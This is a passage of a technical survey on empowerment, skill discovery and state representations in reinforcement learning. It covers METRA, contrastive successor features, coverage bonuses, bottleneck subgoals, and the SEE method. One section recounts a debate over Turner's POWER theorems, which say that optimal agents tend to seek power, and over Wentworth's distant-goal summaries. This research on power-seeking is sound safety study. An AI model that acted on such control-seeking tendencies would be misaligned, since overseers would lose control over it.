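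The contrastive successor features method keeps METRA's reward but learns φ from the contrastive bound and changes how the agent predicts future reward. The agent learns to predict the whole vector of future movement in φ, and the value of an action under code z is that vector's component along z. On six tasks with ten training runs each, the method matched the best earlier coverage on four. It clearly beat METRA on a task with a robot arm and did worse on the four-legged robot with camera images. In a test of reaching given goals, it did better than METRA on one task and somewhat worse on three.

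Neither method performed consistently in a game with five rooms joined by doors and corridors. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the discrete actions, the changing layout and the agent's limited view were the cause. That game resembles the key graph more than an open floor does, so a method's success at locomotion may be weak evidence that it can find keys.

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) uses the same design in a method called GenDa. Like METRA and contrastive successor features, GenDa compares a code with the difference between two learned state descriptions. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues treat all three methods as approximations to the mutual information between a code and a single transition. When they replaced the difference with a more flexible function in their own system, training became less stable and the behaviour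 got worse. The flexible function could respond to the tiny distinctions that make mutual information saturate.

### Rewarding coverage

One can also reward an agent directly for the variety of states it visits. If ρ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the reward −log ρ(s) is higher for rarely visited states. Its average over the agent's visits is the entropy of ρ, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. State marginal matching, the exploration method that Campos and colleagues used, generalises this to any target distribution p*(s) with the reward log p*(s) − log ρ(s). In large environments, the agent has to estimate ρ with a learned model or from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours in the data.

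The method worked in Campos and colleagues' simple mazes but failed in the maze with narrow openings. They attribute the failure to two known weaknesses of curiosity-like bonuses. An agent may use up the bonus near an unexplored region, wander off and never be drawn back. It may also get lost on its way back to the edge of known territory because it still acts partly at random.

Skew-Fit learns skills that cover the state space by making each skill an attempt to reach a particular state. The agent draws its goals from states it has already visited, but gives extra weight to the rare ones. With a typical weighting, a state visited 100 times is chosen as a goal 5 times as often as a state visited 4 times, instead of 25 times as often. As the agent practises reaching rare states, it finds new states nearby, which can then become goals too.

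*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* combines coverage with separation between skills. One part of its reward is high in states that one skill visits often and other skills rarely visit. At one value of a weight, the average of this part equals mutual information. The other part is a novelty bonus that rewards each skill for reaching states that are new to it. The skills expand into new territory until they overlap, then the first part pushes them apart again, and the cycle repeats.

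Novelty gives an agent a reason to try the key once but doesn't give the key lasting value. The first section's bonus is 1/√N, where N counts visits to a state. After four visits to each room, the agent has passed through K, the state that opens the rooms, sixteen times. K then earns a bonus of 1/4 while each room earns 1/2, because the agent must pass through K to reach any room.

Episodic reachability bonuses measure novelty in steps. The agent keeps a memory of states from the current run, and a learned model estimates whether it could have reached its present state from any of them within a few steps. If not, the agent gets a bonus and adds the state to the memory. With a limit of one step, an agent starting from J gets no bonus for reaching a dead end or K, but does get one for reaching a room. Like METRA, this favours using the key because the rooms are further away. A two-step corridor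 to a single dead end would earn the same bonus.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that prioritises states whose futures are hard to predict. The method learns to represent states based on which ones tend to follow one another, and it needs neither an episodic memory nor an explicit measure of distance. It produced complex exploratory behaviour in locomotion and manipulation tasks. Ji and colleagues set out to beat its results in the survival game Crafter.

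This criterion does depend on the agent's future. An agent that varies its behaviour could go from K to any of four rooms, so its future from K is uncertain, whereas from a dead end it is completely predictable. But the future can be unpredictable either because the agent has many choices or because the environment is random, and only the first gives the agent control.

### An action with a random result

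In a deterministic environment, maximizing the entropy of the final state and maximizing mutual information lead to the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when outcomes are random. Suppose J had a fifth action that leads at random to one of eight new states, which the agent can never leave. The agent can choose whether to take this action but can't influence which of the eight states it reaches.

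There are now fifteen possible final states. To maximize their entropy, the agent has to reach each one equally often, so it gambles in 8/15 of its runs and goes to K in only 4/15. For mutual information, the eight new states count as one outcome, because each shows only that the agent gambled. The agent then has eight distinguishable outcomes and uses each 1/8 of the time, so it gambles in 1/8 of its runs and goes to K in 1/2.

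The last column of the table shows how often each first move is optimal for a patient agent when rewards are independent and uniform. Gambling earns the average of eight rewards, which is rarely higher than the best reward among the seven places the agent can choose.

| First move | Maximum entropy | Maximum mutual information | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the key | 27% | 50% | 56% of reward functions |
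| enter a dead end | 20% | 37.5% | 42% |
| gamble | 53% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The first policy achieves 3.91 bits of final-state entropy, but the final state carries at most 2.31 bits of information about which goal the agent was pursuing. The second policy achieves 3.38 bits of entropy and the full 3 bits of information. More random results would make the difference larger. With a thousand, an agent that maximizes entropy would gamble in more than 99% of its runs.

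The same problem affects methods that turn coverage into skills. If an agent adopts each of the fifteen final states as a goal equally often, more than half of its practice goes on goals it can reach only by gambling, and seven out of eight of those attempts fail. EDL with an evenly spread sample of states would also create skills for states the agent can't choose to reach. Fixing the sample in advance means the skills aren't limited by the agent's own experience, but it also removes the information about which states the agent can control.

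### Junctions as subgoals

An older line of work looks for states where skills should end. It treats the environment as a graph, with a link wherever the agent can move from one state to another, and searches for bottleneck states. The agent then learns a skill for reaching each of them. Each skill has a rule for when to stop, so unlike the fixed-length skills in the earlier sections, it can end at K and let the agent choose a room afterwards.

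In 2007, Şimşek and Barto proposed using betweenness to choose subgoals. For each pair of states, some fraction of the shortest routes from one to the other passes through a given state. That state's betweenness is the sum of these fractions over all pairs, and states that score higher than their neighbours become subgoals. On the key graph, the routes from J to the four rooms all pass through K, so K has a betweenness of 4. Every other state, including J, scores zero because no shortest route between two other states passes through it.

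Q-cut looks for a way to divide the graph into two large parts by cutting few links. One suitable score multiplies the number of states in one part by the number in the other, then divides by the number of links cut. Cutting the link between J and K separates four states from five and scores 20. Cutting off a single dead end separates one state from eight and scores 8. The best subgoal is again K.

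Eigenoptions use the same graph but are computed from the eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every state, and in the first few eigenvectors this number changes slowly between neighbouring states. Each eigenvector e defines a skill with the reward e(s′) − e(s), which has the same form as METRA's reward in one dimension. On the key graph, with moves treated as two-way, the first useful eigenvector assigns 1.49 to the dead ends, 1 to J, −0.79 to K and −1.17 to the rooms. From J, increasing values lead to a dead end, and decreasing values lead through K to a room. Eigenoptions therefore take the agent across a bottleneck instead of stopping there, and like METRA they favour the far ends of the environment.

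All these calculations need a graph with discrete states, which a robot with continuous positions doesn't have. They also treat all links the same, whether the agent can use them at will or only by luck.

### Empowerment at doorways

Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, connect bottlenecks with potential empowerment. Suppose an agent starts from s₀ again and again, and each run stops at a random time. Let N(s₊) be the expected number of runs until one of them ends in s₊ if the agent draws a new skill at random for each run, and let N(s₊ | z) be the expected number if it uses skill z every time. They prove that

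E_pot(s₀) = max E[ log N(s₊) − log N(s₊ | z) ],

where the average runs over skills and the states they end in, and the maximum over skill sets. Potential empowerment is therefore the greatest average saving, on a logarithmic scale, from committing to a skill. From K, an agent that picks a room at random needs four runs on average to end in R1, and an agent that uses the skill for R1 needs one. The saving is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the same value as before.

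The proof uses the fact that if each run ends in s₊ with probability p, the expected number of runs until one does is 1/p. The difference between the two logarithms is therefore log[ p(s₊ | s₀, z) / p(s₊ | s₀) ], and its average is mutual information. Ji and colleagues call N a hitting time, but it counts whole runs, not steps. They also define a variant in which the agent draws a new skill when one ends and continues from the state it has reached. For that variant, empowerment equals the average reduction in a form of temporal distance, and the definition still works in continuous spaces.

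Their heading for the first result is that bottleneck states are states of high potential empowerment. The equation alone doesn't establish this, since it holds at every state. The evidence comes from their experiments on eight-by-eight grids divided by a wall with one opening. Without the wall, potential empowerment was highest in the middle of the grid. With the wall, the discount factor mattered:

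| Opening in the wall | Highest at γ = 0.5 | Highest at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| in the centre | the opening | the opening |
| in a corner | the middle of each side | the opening |

The paper counts steps from zero, so a run lasts one step on average at γ = 0.5 and 19 steps at γ = 0.95. An agent in a doorway with wall on two sides can go forward, go back or stay, which gives it three possible next states, while an agent on open floor has five. The doorway gives quick access to the areas it connects, but this helps only if the agent has time to go some way into them. A short horizon therefore tends to favour open floor, and a long one favours doorways. The variant with repeated skills gave a very similar map.

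An agent can pass through these doorways in both directions. In the key graph, K is the only bottleneck by betweenness, and an agent can pass through it in only one direction. J has more potential empowerment than K because an agent at J can still choose the dead ends as well as the rooms. So a bottleneck need not be the state with the most control, and it may offer none.

The table compares K with three other gates. Each gate is one step from a starting state and leads to rooms that the agent can never leave. Unpredictability is the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random, and POWER is calculated with independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1.

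| Gate | Furthest room | Unpredictability | Betweenness | Potential empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: the agent chooses among four rooms | 2 steps | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Corridor: one room | 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lottery: chance picks one of eight rooms | 2 steps | 3 bits | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Funnel: four starting states, one room | 2 steps | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Distance and a first-visit novelty bonus are the same for all four gates. Unpredictability depends on what comes next, but it is highest for the lottery. Betweenness counts the routes through a gate, so the funnel and K get the same score, even though everything that enters the funnel ends up in one place. Only potential empowerment and POWER are higher at K than at the other three. Calculating them requires knowing which futures the agent can bring about by choice, which a record of the states it has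 visited, or of the links between them, doesn't contain.

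## Which features of the world the learned description keeps

A skill discriminator is trained to predict which skill an agent was running, given the agent's start and end states. It can ignore any detail of those states that doesn't help the prediction, so training it also produces a state abstraction. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* presents mutual-information methods as a way to learn state descriptions suited to reaching goals. Whether such a description keeps the features that matter for control depends partly on whether it describes the start state or the end state.

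### Two descriptions of the same state

Bastankhah and colleagues write the discriminator as

q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s₊)),

where s₀ is the starting state and s₊ is the state at the random stopping time. They call φ the forward representation and ψ the backward representation, and they assume that both are minimal. This means that the pair keeps everything that helps identify the skill, and that two states share a description exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of the skills.

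The forward representation φ groups states by what the agent can do next. Two states have the same representation if every action in the first has a counterpart in the second with the same results, even if the two actions have different names. Suppose button A makes a game character jump and button B makes it crouch, and another version of the game swaps the buttons. The starting states of the two versions have the same forward representation, but the same skill requires pressing A in one version and B in the other. An agent that saw only φ wouldn't know which button to press, so φ can't always replace the full state as the policy's input.

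The backward representation groups states by how the agent reached them. Two states have the same representation if, from any given start, the ratio between their occupancies is the same under every policy. Either state is then equally good evidence about which skill the agent was running.

In the first section's door example, if chance decides whether the door is locked, φ keeps the locked and open states apart but ψ merges them, because no policy can change their relative likelihood.

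The backward representation is therefore a sensible description of goals, but a poor guide to how much control a state offers. In the previous section's gamble, an action led at random to one of eight new states. For an agent that always starts from J, ψ merges all eight, so the agent practises the gamble as one goal instead of eight. Merging them would be a mistake if one of the eight contained a key, because that state would offer more control than the others.

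METRA and contrastive successor features use a single function for both roles. Bastankhah and colleagues tested one way this could fail, in a small environment where an agent at state A can move to b or c, which offer the same options afterwards. When they forced the discriminator to treat b and c as the same outcome because their forward representations were identical, empowerment at A fell from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero. The agent could still choose between b and c, but the discriminator could no longer detect the choice. A single function can avoid this loss by keeping b and c apart, but its description is then finer than φ needs.

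### Features the agent can ignore

To say which features a description should drop, Bastankhah and colleagues split the state into three parts, s = (y, w, e), that change according to

p(s′ | s, a) = p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e).

The agent's actions affect only y, but w also affects y, so the control-relevant part is x = (y, w). The third part, e, is control-irrelevant because actions don't affect it and it doesn't affect y. For a warehouse robot, y might be the robot's position, w the state of a gate that opens on a timer, and e a flickering sign.

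Their main theorem says that at least one skill set with the greatest possible mutual information ignores e entirely. The proof has three steps:

1. The final value of e carries no information about the skill, because no action affects it.
2. A skill could still react to e, for example by turning left whenever the sign is lit. But the sign then serves only as a source of randomness, which the agent can imitate. Find the final value of e for which x reveals the most about the skill. Then replace each skill with one that acts as if e were on its way to that value, choosing its actions at random with the matching probabilities. The new skills reveal at least as much as the old ones, and they never look at the sign.
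3. The new skills may depend on the time as well as the state. A standard theorem about MDPs supplies, for each of them, an ordinary policy with the same discounted occupancy.

The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal skill sets that react to e. If the robot can open a crate with either hand, it could choose the hand based on the sign without changing its score. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, policy minimality, which says that among policies with the same occupancies, the agent uses one whose actions have the least mutual information with the state. If the representations are also minimal, and e can eventually get from any value to any other, they conclude that both φ and ψ ignore e.

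These assumptions matter a lot because the mutual-information score doesn't penalise an agent for paying attention to the sign. Bastankhah and colleagues argue that existing methods may not need an explicit penalty. These methods usually take their description from the discriminator's final output, which is a guess about the skill, so there is little reason for the description to contain anything else.

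### Features that matter but can disappear

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that φ and ψ together can fail to preserve relevant features. In their counterexample, the agent enters one of two states at random, so ψ merges them. In both states, one action always leads to the left room and another always leads to the right room. A third action leads left 20% of the time in one state and 50% of the time in the other. Because its results are a blend of the other two actions' results, the optimal skills never use it, so φ merges the states as well.

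This loss is fairly harmless. For any reward that depends only on the state, one of the two reliable actions is at least as good as the blend, so the merged states have the same POWER.

In another example, the learned description loses something more important, which is how reliably the agent can reach the room it aims for. Suppose an agent at either of two junctions can aim for a left room or a right room, but it slips into a pit half the time at the first junction and one time in ten at the second. Once it is in a room or the pit, it can never leave. At either junction, seeing the agent in the left room proves that it aimed left, and seeing it in the pit leaves left and right equally likely. By the definition of minimality, φ must therefore merge the two junctions. Yet the agent has 0.5 bits of empowerment at the first junction and 0.9 bits at the second. With independent uniform rewards,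 its POWER is 0.58 at the first and 0.65 at the second.

The discriminator uses what each outcome indicates about the skill. Measuring control also requires knowing how often each outcome happens, so a description that is good enough for the discriminator may not be good enough for measuring control.

Bastankhah and colleagues give conditions under which the backward representation ψ alone keeps every control-relevant feature. The control-relevant part of the world, x, must be deterministic, the discriminator must judge skills by the state after exactly n steps, and any two values of x must be reachable in n steps from some common starting point. An optimal skill set then reaches every state reachable in n steps, and each final state rules out the skills that lead elsewhere. Bastankhah and colleagues checked this on 50 random deterministic environments with five states each and found no two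 states with the same ψ.

The key graph is deterministic but fails the last condition. If skills run for two moves, none ends at K, so the discriminator gets no data from which to learn a description of K. A random stopping time solves the problem in this case because some runs then end at K. K gets its own description, in which one of the four room skills is running and each is equally likely.

### Tests with added noise

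Bastankhah and colleagues tested the invariance result by adding random numbers to the state in three simulated environments. These numbers were correlated over time and affected nothing else.

| Environment | Original state | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| a point moving in a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| a four-legged robot | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| a kitchen scene seen by camera | 64 × 64 × 3 pixel values | 10 × 10 × 3 values |

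Bastankhah and colleagues trained METRA in each environment, then varied one part of the state at a time and recorded how much the learned description changed. The description was at least about a thousand times more sensitive to the original state than to the noise. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the point's two coordinates from the description almost perfectly. The description still ignored the noise when they enlarged the networks, so the result didn't depend on the networks being too small to represent the noise.

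They also froze the description and trained a new agent on top of it with an ordinary task reward. In all three environments, this agent earned substantially higher returns than one that saw the raw, noisy state. Removing the noise therefore helps, but other ways of removing it might help as much. The added numbers affected nothing, so these tests don't show whether training preserves features like the warehouse gate, which the robot can't influence but has to take into account.

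Two rival methods had more trouble with noise. One of them, bisimulation, merges states that have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group of merged states. In the maze, it ignored uncorrelated noise but picked up noise that was correlated over time, apparently because it relies on a learned model of the future, which can partly predict such noise. It also became much less sensitive to one coordinate when the reward depended only on the other. A description that drops a coordinate because it doesn't affect the current reward may be useless for the next task.

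AC-State, the second method, learns to predict the first action an agent took on its way from one observation to a later one. Its guarantee holds only when the data come from a policy whose actions don't depend on the noise. When Bastankhah and colleagues collected data with a policy that mostly headed for a fixed goal, the description left out most of the noise. When they let the noise influence the policy more, the description included more of it. Skill learning has an advantage because the agent collects its own data, and the objective gives the agent no reason to act on the noise.

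### Training the description directly

*Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) uses empowerment to determine what the description should contain. An encoder turns each observation into a code, and the policy receives only the code. If the encoder merges observations it should keep apart, the agent has fewer distinguishable skills.

An agent in a row of three cells, with walls at both ends, starts in cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability. It moves one step left or right, staying put if it hits a wall. If the encoder separates the two starting cells, the agent has 1 bit of control from each. If the encoder merges them, a move to the left ends in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability, and a move to the right ends in cell 2 or cell 3 with equal probability. An agent found in cell 2 could have made either move, so control falls to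 0.5 bits.

Levy and colleagues also point out that merging two starts forces the agent to use the same skills from both. In a square room, the useful skills from the top-left corner move the agent down and to the right, while those from the bottom-right corner move it up and to the left.

Their theorem shows that no encoder gives higher empowerment on average than one that outputs a sufficient statistic, a summary that predicts the next observation after each action as well as the full observation does. But the full observation is itself a sufficient statistic, so an encoder that keeps everything also achieves the maximum. Under this theorem, an agent therefore has a reason to avoid harmful merging but no reason to discard the flickering sign. A sufficient statistic may even have to include the sign if its current state helps predict its next one.

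Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues prove a stronger result for one algorithm, contrastive successor features, in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Under their assumptions, the learned description is a linear transformation of the true state, φ = A·s, even if the agent sees only camera images. The main assumptions are that the skill codes point in enough directions to span the state space, that state changes are concentrated around the direction of the current code, that these changes cover all directions evenly, and that training finds the best possible discriminator.

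This is consistent with the invariance result, even though the true state includes the sign. The theorem assumes that changes in the state line up with the skill code, which means the agent can push every part of the state in any direction. The sign would violate this assumption, so the theorem covers only worlds that contain nothing irrelevant.

Reizinger and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could recover the true state of simulated robots from the learned description. The fit was strong when the robots observed the state directly. With camera images, it was high for the state but moderate for changes in the state. Using a small fixed set of skills worsened the fit and narrowed the range of states the agent visited, as the theory predicts. When the description had fewer dimensions than the state, a linear formula could no longer recover the state, but the skills still worked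 well on later tasks. So an agent may not need a complete description of the state to be useful.

### An action log that equalises POWER

The state description also affects the measures of control. Suppose every state on the key graph has four buttons, which select the usual moves at J and K and do nothing in the dead ends and rooms. Now suppose the state also includes a log of every press. A press in D1 leaves the agent in D1 but lengthens the log, so it formally moves the agent to a new state, and each of the four buttons leads to a different one. The same is true everywhere else, so every state is now the root of an identical endless tree with four branches at each node.

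If every node has an independent uniform reward, all states have the same POWER. When γ is close to 1, this POWER is about 0.91, which is the best long-run average reward along any path down the tree. Without the log, POWER ranged from 1/2 in a dead end to 7/8 at J.

Empowerment has the same problem. The log reveals every press, so n-step empowerment is 2n bits in every state, and an agent can achieve it from a dead end by pressing buttons that change nothing but the log. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because the agent controls the log, which makes it part of y.

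A critic of the POWER theorems objected that a log of a capable agent's actions shouldn't change what the agent tries to do if the log has no other effects, so a theory in which the log removes the tendency to seek power must be missing something. Realistic worlds may already contain such logs. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present generally reveals everything the agent has done.

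Turner, the POWER paper's lead author, accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. In the original environment, a reward function assigns one number to R1. Its translation into the environment with the log assigns that same number to every node where the agent is in R1, whatever the log contains. These translated rewards restore all the original POWER values and optimality probabilities. Drawing a separate reward for each node instead produces goals largely about the log, such as having pressed button 2, then 4, then 1. An agent can satisfy such a goal equally well from a dead end, so it has no reason to fetch the key.

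Turner also argued that an ordinary recording differs from the log because an agent can no longer affect a security camera's footage after someone destroys it. The critic replied that one can stipulate a log that always detects the agent's choices, even when those choices have no other effect.

By the end, the critic and Turner disagreed mainly about which goals to count. The critic wanted to give more weight to goals with short descriptions, because designers are more likely to build systems that pursue them. Turner agreed that one could calculate POWER for such a distribution, and expected power-seeking to remain common among the structured goals people would choose. But the symmetry theorems don't prove this, because they give equal weight to every reassignment of rewards among states.

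Turner's reply seems right as a defence of the theorems. It also means that a comparison such as 7/8 against 1/2 depends on first deciding that locations matter and logs don't. Designers make the same kind of decision when they restrict empowerment to chosen variables, such as an agent's inventory. They can't avoid this decision by counting every difference, since Ji and colleagues showed that empowerment can be useless when rewards don't depend on the differences it counts.

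### Summaries that distant goals depend on

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested a way to derive this decision from the structure of the world. He objected that an MDP treats the whole world as a single object, when real worlds have many parts, most of which affect each other only indirectly. Noise between the parts hides most of the detail. For instance, anything more than a few microns from a transistor responds to whether it is on or off but not to its exact voltage.

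Let X be everything near the agent, Y everything far away, and f(X) a summary of X. Suppose that Y depends on X only through the summary:

p(Y | X) = p(Y | f(X)).

Two arrangements of X with the same summary f(X) give the same probabilities for everything far away, Y. An agent whose goals concern only Y gets the same expected utility from both, so it gains nothing by choosing between them. If it wants to control anything about X, it will want to control f(X).

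The panel of ten light switches from an earlier section gave an agent 10 bits of empowerment, one for each switch. If a distant power station responds only to the number of lights that are on, the agent can send it at most 3.46 bits, because there are only eleven possible totals. Wentworth's own example is a strategy game in which players must spend resources to build and destroy units and buildings. Over a long game, the layout of the map matters less than a few resource counts, so players with quite different long-term plans would compete for the same resources.

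This approach treats the action log differently than a description learned through empowerment does. The table compares four kinds of feature, assuming that the learned description is minimal and keeps everything relevant to control, and that all the agent's goals are distant.

| Feature | Can the agent affect it? | Does it affect distant outcomes? | Description learned through empowerment | Summary f(X) |
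|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot's position | yes | yes | keeps it | keeps it |
| the gate on a timer | no | yes | keeps it | keeps it |
| the flickering sign | no | no | drops it | drops it |
| the action log | yes | no | keeps it | drops it |

The argument supports the claim that agents with distant goals have no use for control beyond the summary. Turner added that an agent might not care about the summary either, for example if it values all outcomes equally. The argument doesn't guarantee that the summary is small, and it doesn't apply to agents with goals about their immediate surroundings. It also doesn't show that a skill-learning agent would discover the summary, because mutual information rewards control over all ten switches. Wentworth expected this account to agree with POWER but did not prove this.

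Even when all goals depend on the same summary, they may favour different values of it. At the start of the key graph, any useful summary includes whether the agent takes the key, but not how it grips it. But an agent that wants to settle in a dead end has to leave the key behind, so we can't conclude from the summary alone that most goals favour taking the key.

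## Using skills to find and seek states with more control

On the key graph, the skills that maximize mutual information leave the agent with little control afterwards. If each skill lasts one move from J, the four optimal skills lead to D1, D2, D3 and K. The agent has 2 bits of one-step empowerment at K and none in a dead end, so if it picks one of these skills at random, it ends with 0.5 bits on average. An agent that always moved to K would have 2 bits. With two-move skills, the agent ends with no empowerment, because all seven optimal skills lead to a dead end or a room.

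This matters to an agent that learns its task only after moving. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the states reached by a random one-step skill have an average POWER of 0.575, while K has a POWER of 0.8.

Skills let an agent use the control that a state already offers, so the agent needs a second objective to gain more control. The natural choice is to reward it for visiting states with high potential empowerment, but this requires solving a separate maximization problem to estimate potential empowerment at every state the agent might visit.

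### Estimates based on action sequences

The standard exact algorithm for channel capacity, Blahut–Arimoto, enumerates every possible action sequence. Choosing among five actions at each of five steps gives 3,125 sequences, but choosing among 17 actions at each of 100 steps gives about 10¹²³.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced this enumeration with neural networks. In its method, VIM, one network proposes action sequences, and another uses the starting and final states to predict which sequence the agent took. This gives the same kind of lower bound as a skill discriminator. VIM also learns a function that estimates the empowerment of any state directly. The agent takes the single action that leads to the highest estimated empowerment, then repeats the calculation, instead of carrying out the proposed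 sequences.

In one experiment, a locked door separated two rooms and the agent could pick up a key. Estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In other environments, one agent built a wall to hold back lava and another learned to escape a predator. All these experiments used sequences of five steps, so the estimate at a given state could not reflect a key six steps away. The sequences were open-loop, meaning fixed in advance, as in the original definition of empowerment.

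Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, avoided the lower bound. Their method, LatentGCE, learns compressed descriptions of states and action sequences in which the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise. Information theory has an exact formula for the capacity of such a channel:

capacity = max ½ · Σ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P.

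Here gᵢ is how strongly the i-th independent combination of actions affects the outcome relative to the noise, and pᵢ is the share of a total effort P that the agent puts into it. If P = 1 and there is only one combination, with g = 15, the capacity is 2 bits.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, which has the most empowerment when it is upright because gravity then helps it reach other states. An agent trained on LatentGCE's estimates learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it, but one trained on VIM's estimates did not. LatentGCE also kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing. But LatentGCE is still open-loop, and it needs data that cover many action sequences in the regions where empowerment is high. This coverage becomes harder to get as the number of joints grows.

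These methods already separated the behaviour used to measure empowerment from the policy that seeks it. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) does the same, but its method needs a differentiable model of the environment. Newer methods use skills to measure empowerment.

### How Skills Estimate Empowerment works

*Scaling Empowered Agents* introduces a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). Ji and colleagues start from the observation that a state with high potential empowerment is a good place to begin many different skills. SEE therefore trains a skill policy to show what the agent can do from a state, and a seeking policy to find states where it can do more. Each round of training has five steps:

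1. Run the seeking policy for a fixed number of steps and record the state s₀ that it reaches.
2. Draw a skill code z at random and run the skill policy π(a | s, z; s₀) for the rest of the episode. This policy receives the starting state s₀ as well as the current state s.
3. Train a classifier to identify z from an earlier state and a later one, a random, geometrically distributed number of steps apart.
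4. Use the classifier's score as a reward to improve the skill policy.
5. Estimate the empowerment of the states the agent visited, and use those estimates as a reward to improve the seeking policy.

SEE's classifier has the same form as the one in contrastive successor features, but it compares states that may be many steps apart instead of neighbouring states. A skill must therefore have a lasting effect.

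The fifth step relies on a value function, which predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. Write V(s₀; s₀, z) for the value of starting skill z at s₀, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it is a weighted average of the rewards. If the reward is log q(z | s₀, s₊) − log p(z), the average of V over the skill codes satisfies

E[ V(s₀; s₀, z) ] ≤ I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) ≤ E_pot(s₀).

The first inequality holds because the classifier may be imperfect, and the second because the skills may be. For example, suppose the agent is at K on the key graph and has four equally likely skills, one for each room, which the classifier always identifies. Each skill earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits at every step, so the estimate is 2 bits. In a dead end, all skills lead to the same state, so the estimate is zero.

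Because V is a neural network, SEE can estimate a state's empowerment without running any skills there, by averaging V over eight random codes. But V is only likely to be accurate near states where skills have started. If skills always started at J, the agent would never practise starting one at K. Each episode therefore has two stages, so that the seeking policy supplies new starting points and running skills from them measures how much control each one offers.

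Ji and colleagues prove that alternately fitting the classifier perfectly and improving the skill policy never lowers the mutual information at a fixed starting state. They note that these conditions don't hold with neural networks, and that *Variational Intrinsic Control* had already proved versions of the result.

Estimates that are valid lower bounds at every state can still rank the states wrongly. Suppose the agent has learned to reach only two of the four rooms behind K, but all three exits from another junction. The estimates are 1 bit for K and 1.58 bits for the other junction, although K's true value is 2 bits. The seeking policy would then send the agent to the other junction more often, leaving it less practice at K, which could correct the mistake.

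SEE needs the penalty term that METRA's policy reward omits, because without it the value function is no longer a lower bound on empowerment. The penalty also discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues leave it out for the first 30% of training, phase it in over the next 50%, and apply it in full for the rest.

### What the agents learned to do

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in four settings. In each one, they chose which parts of the state the classifier received as input, which determined the kinds of control that counted.

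| Setting | What the classifier sees | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: a four-legged robot in a closed arena | all 42 state variables | walks to the centre and stays there | spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer: the same robot and a ball | the ball's position | approaches the ball | kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench: a gripper and three blocks | the blocks' positions | moves behind the blocks and stays there | knock them in different directions |
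| Craftax-Classic: a survival game | 12 inventory variables | gathers materials and makes tools | mine, build and craft |

Ant and AntSoccer use the same robot in the same arena, but the seeking policy takes the robot to different places because the classifier receives different variables.

In the three robot settings, the seeking policy ran for 100 steps, then a skill ran for 300. SEE and LatentGCE each had five training runs with different random seeds, and VIM had three. In Ant, the policies trained with the two older methods barely moved. In AntSoccer, they didn't reliably approach the ball, and LatentGCE sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the robot should have less control over it. In BuilderBench, they disturbed the blocks but didn't stay close to them.

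These comparisons favour SEE, but the true empowerment can't be computed in these environments, so Ji and colleagues measured the distance to where they expected it to be high, such as the centre of the arena. They also had to reimplement both older methods, because neither had complete public code. Their versions reproduced the published pattern on the pendulum, where LatentGCE worked and VIM didn't, but that is weaker evidence that they were well tuned for a 42-variable robot. In AntSoccer, the robot also began four-fifths of the way from its usual starting point to the ball, which made the task easier.

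Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition, and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating an enemy, but SEE doesn't reward the agent for unlocking them. After one billion steps, SEE's agents consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier method for exploring without task rewards unlocked about 5.5. That method, by Mohamed and colleagues, seeks states with unpredictable futures and had beaten three established exploration methods in this game.

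The improvement is substantial, but the comparison somewhat favors SEE. To train the classifier, SEE copies game states and runs extra skills from them. The reported total excludes these extra steps, so a billion reported steps involve about 1.9 billion simulated ones. The classifier also takes only the inventory as input, and many achievements consist of getting or using an item, so an agent trained to vary its inventory has an advantage on this measure.

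The achievement count also combines both policies. The seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps, then a random skill acts for up to 900 more. In one published episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword while seeking empowerment. From there, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. The total of 7 to 8 achievements therefore doesn't measure how much control the agent had when it stopped seeking more.

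### Accumulating control and using it

In Ji and colleagues' plots, estimated empowerment rises while the seeking policy runs and falls after a skill takes over, as expected from the two objectives. Ji and colleagues describe the agent as accruing empowerment and then spending it. The plots come from a single training run and four skills in each environment, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how consistent the pattern is.

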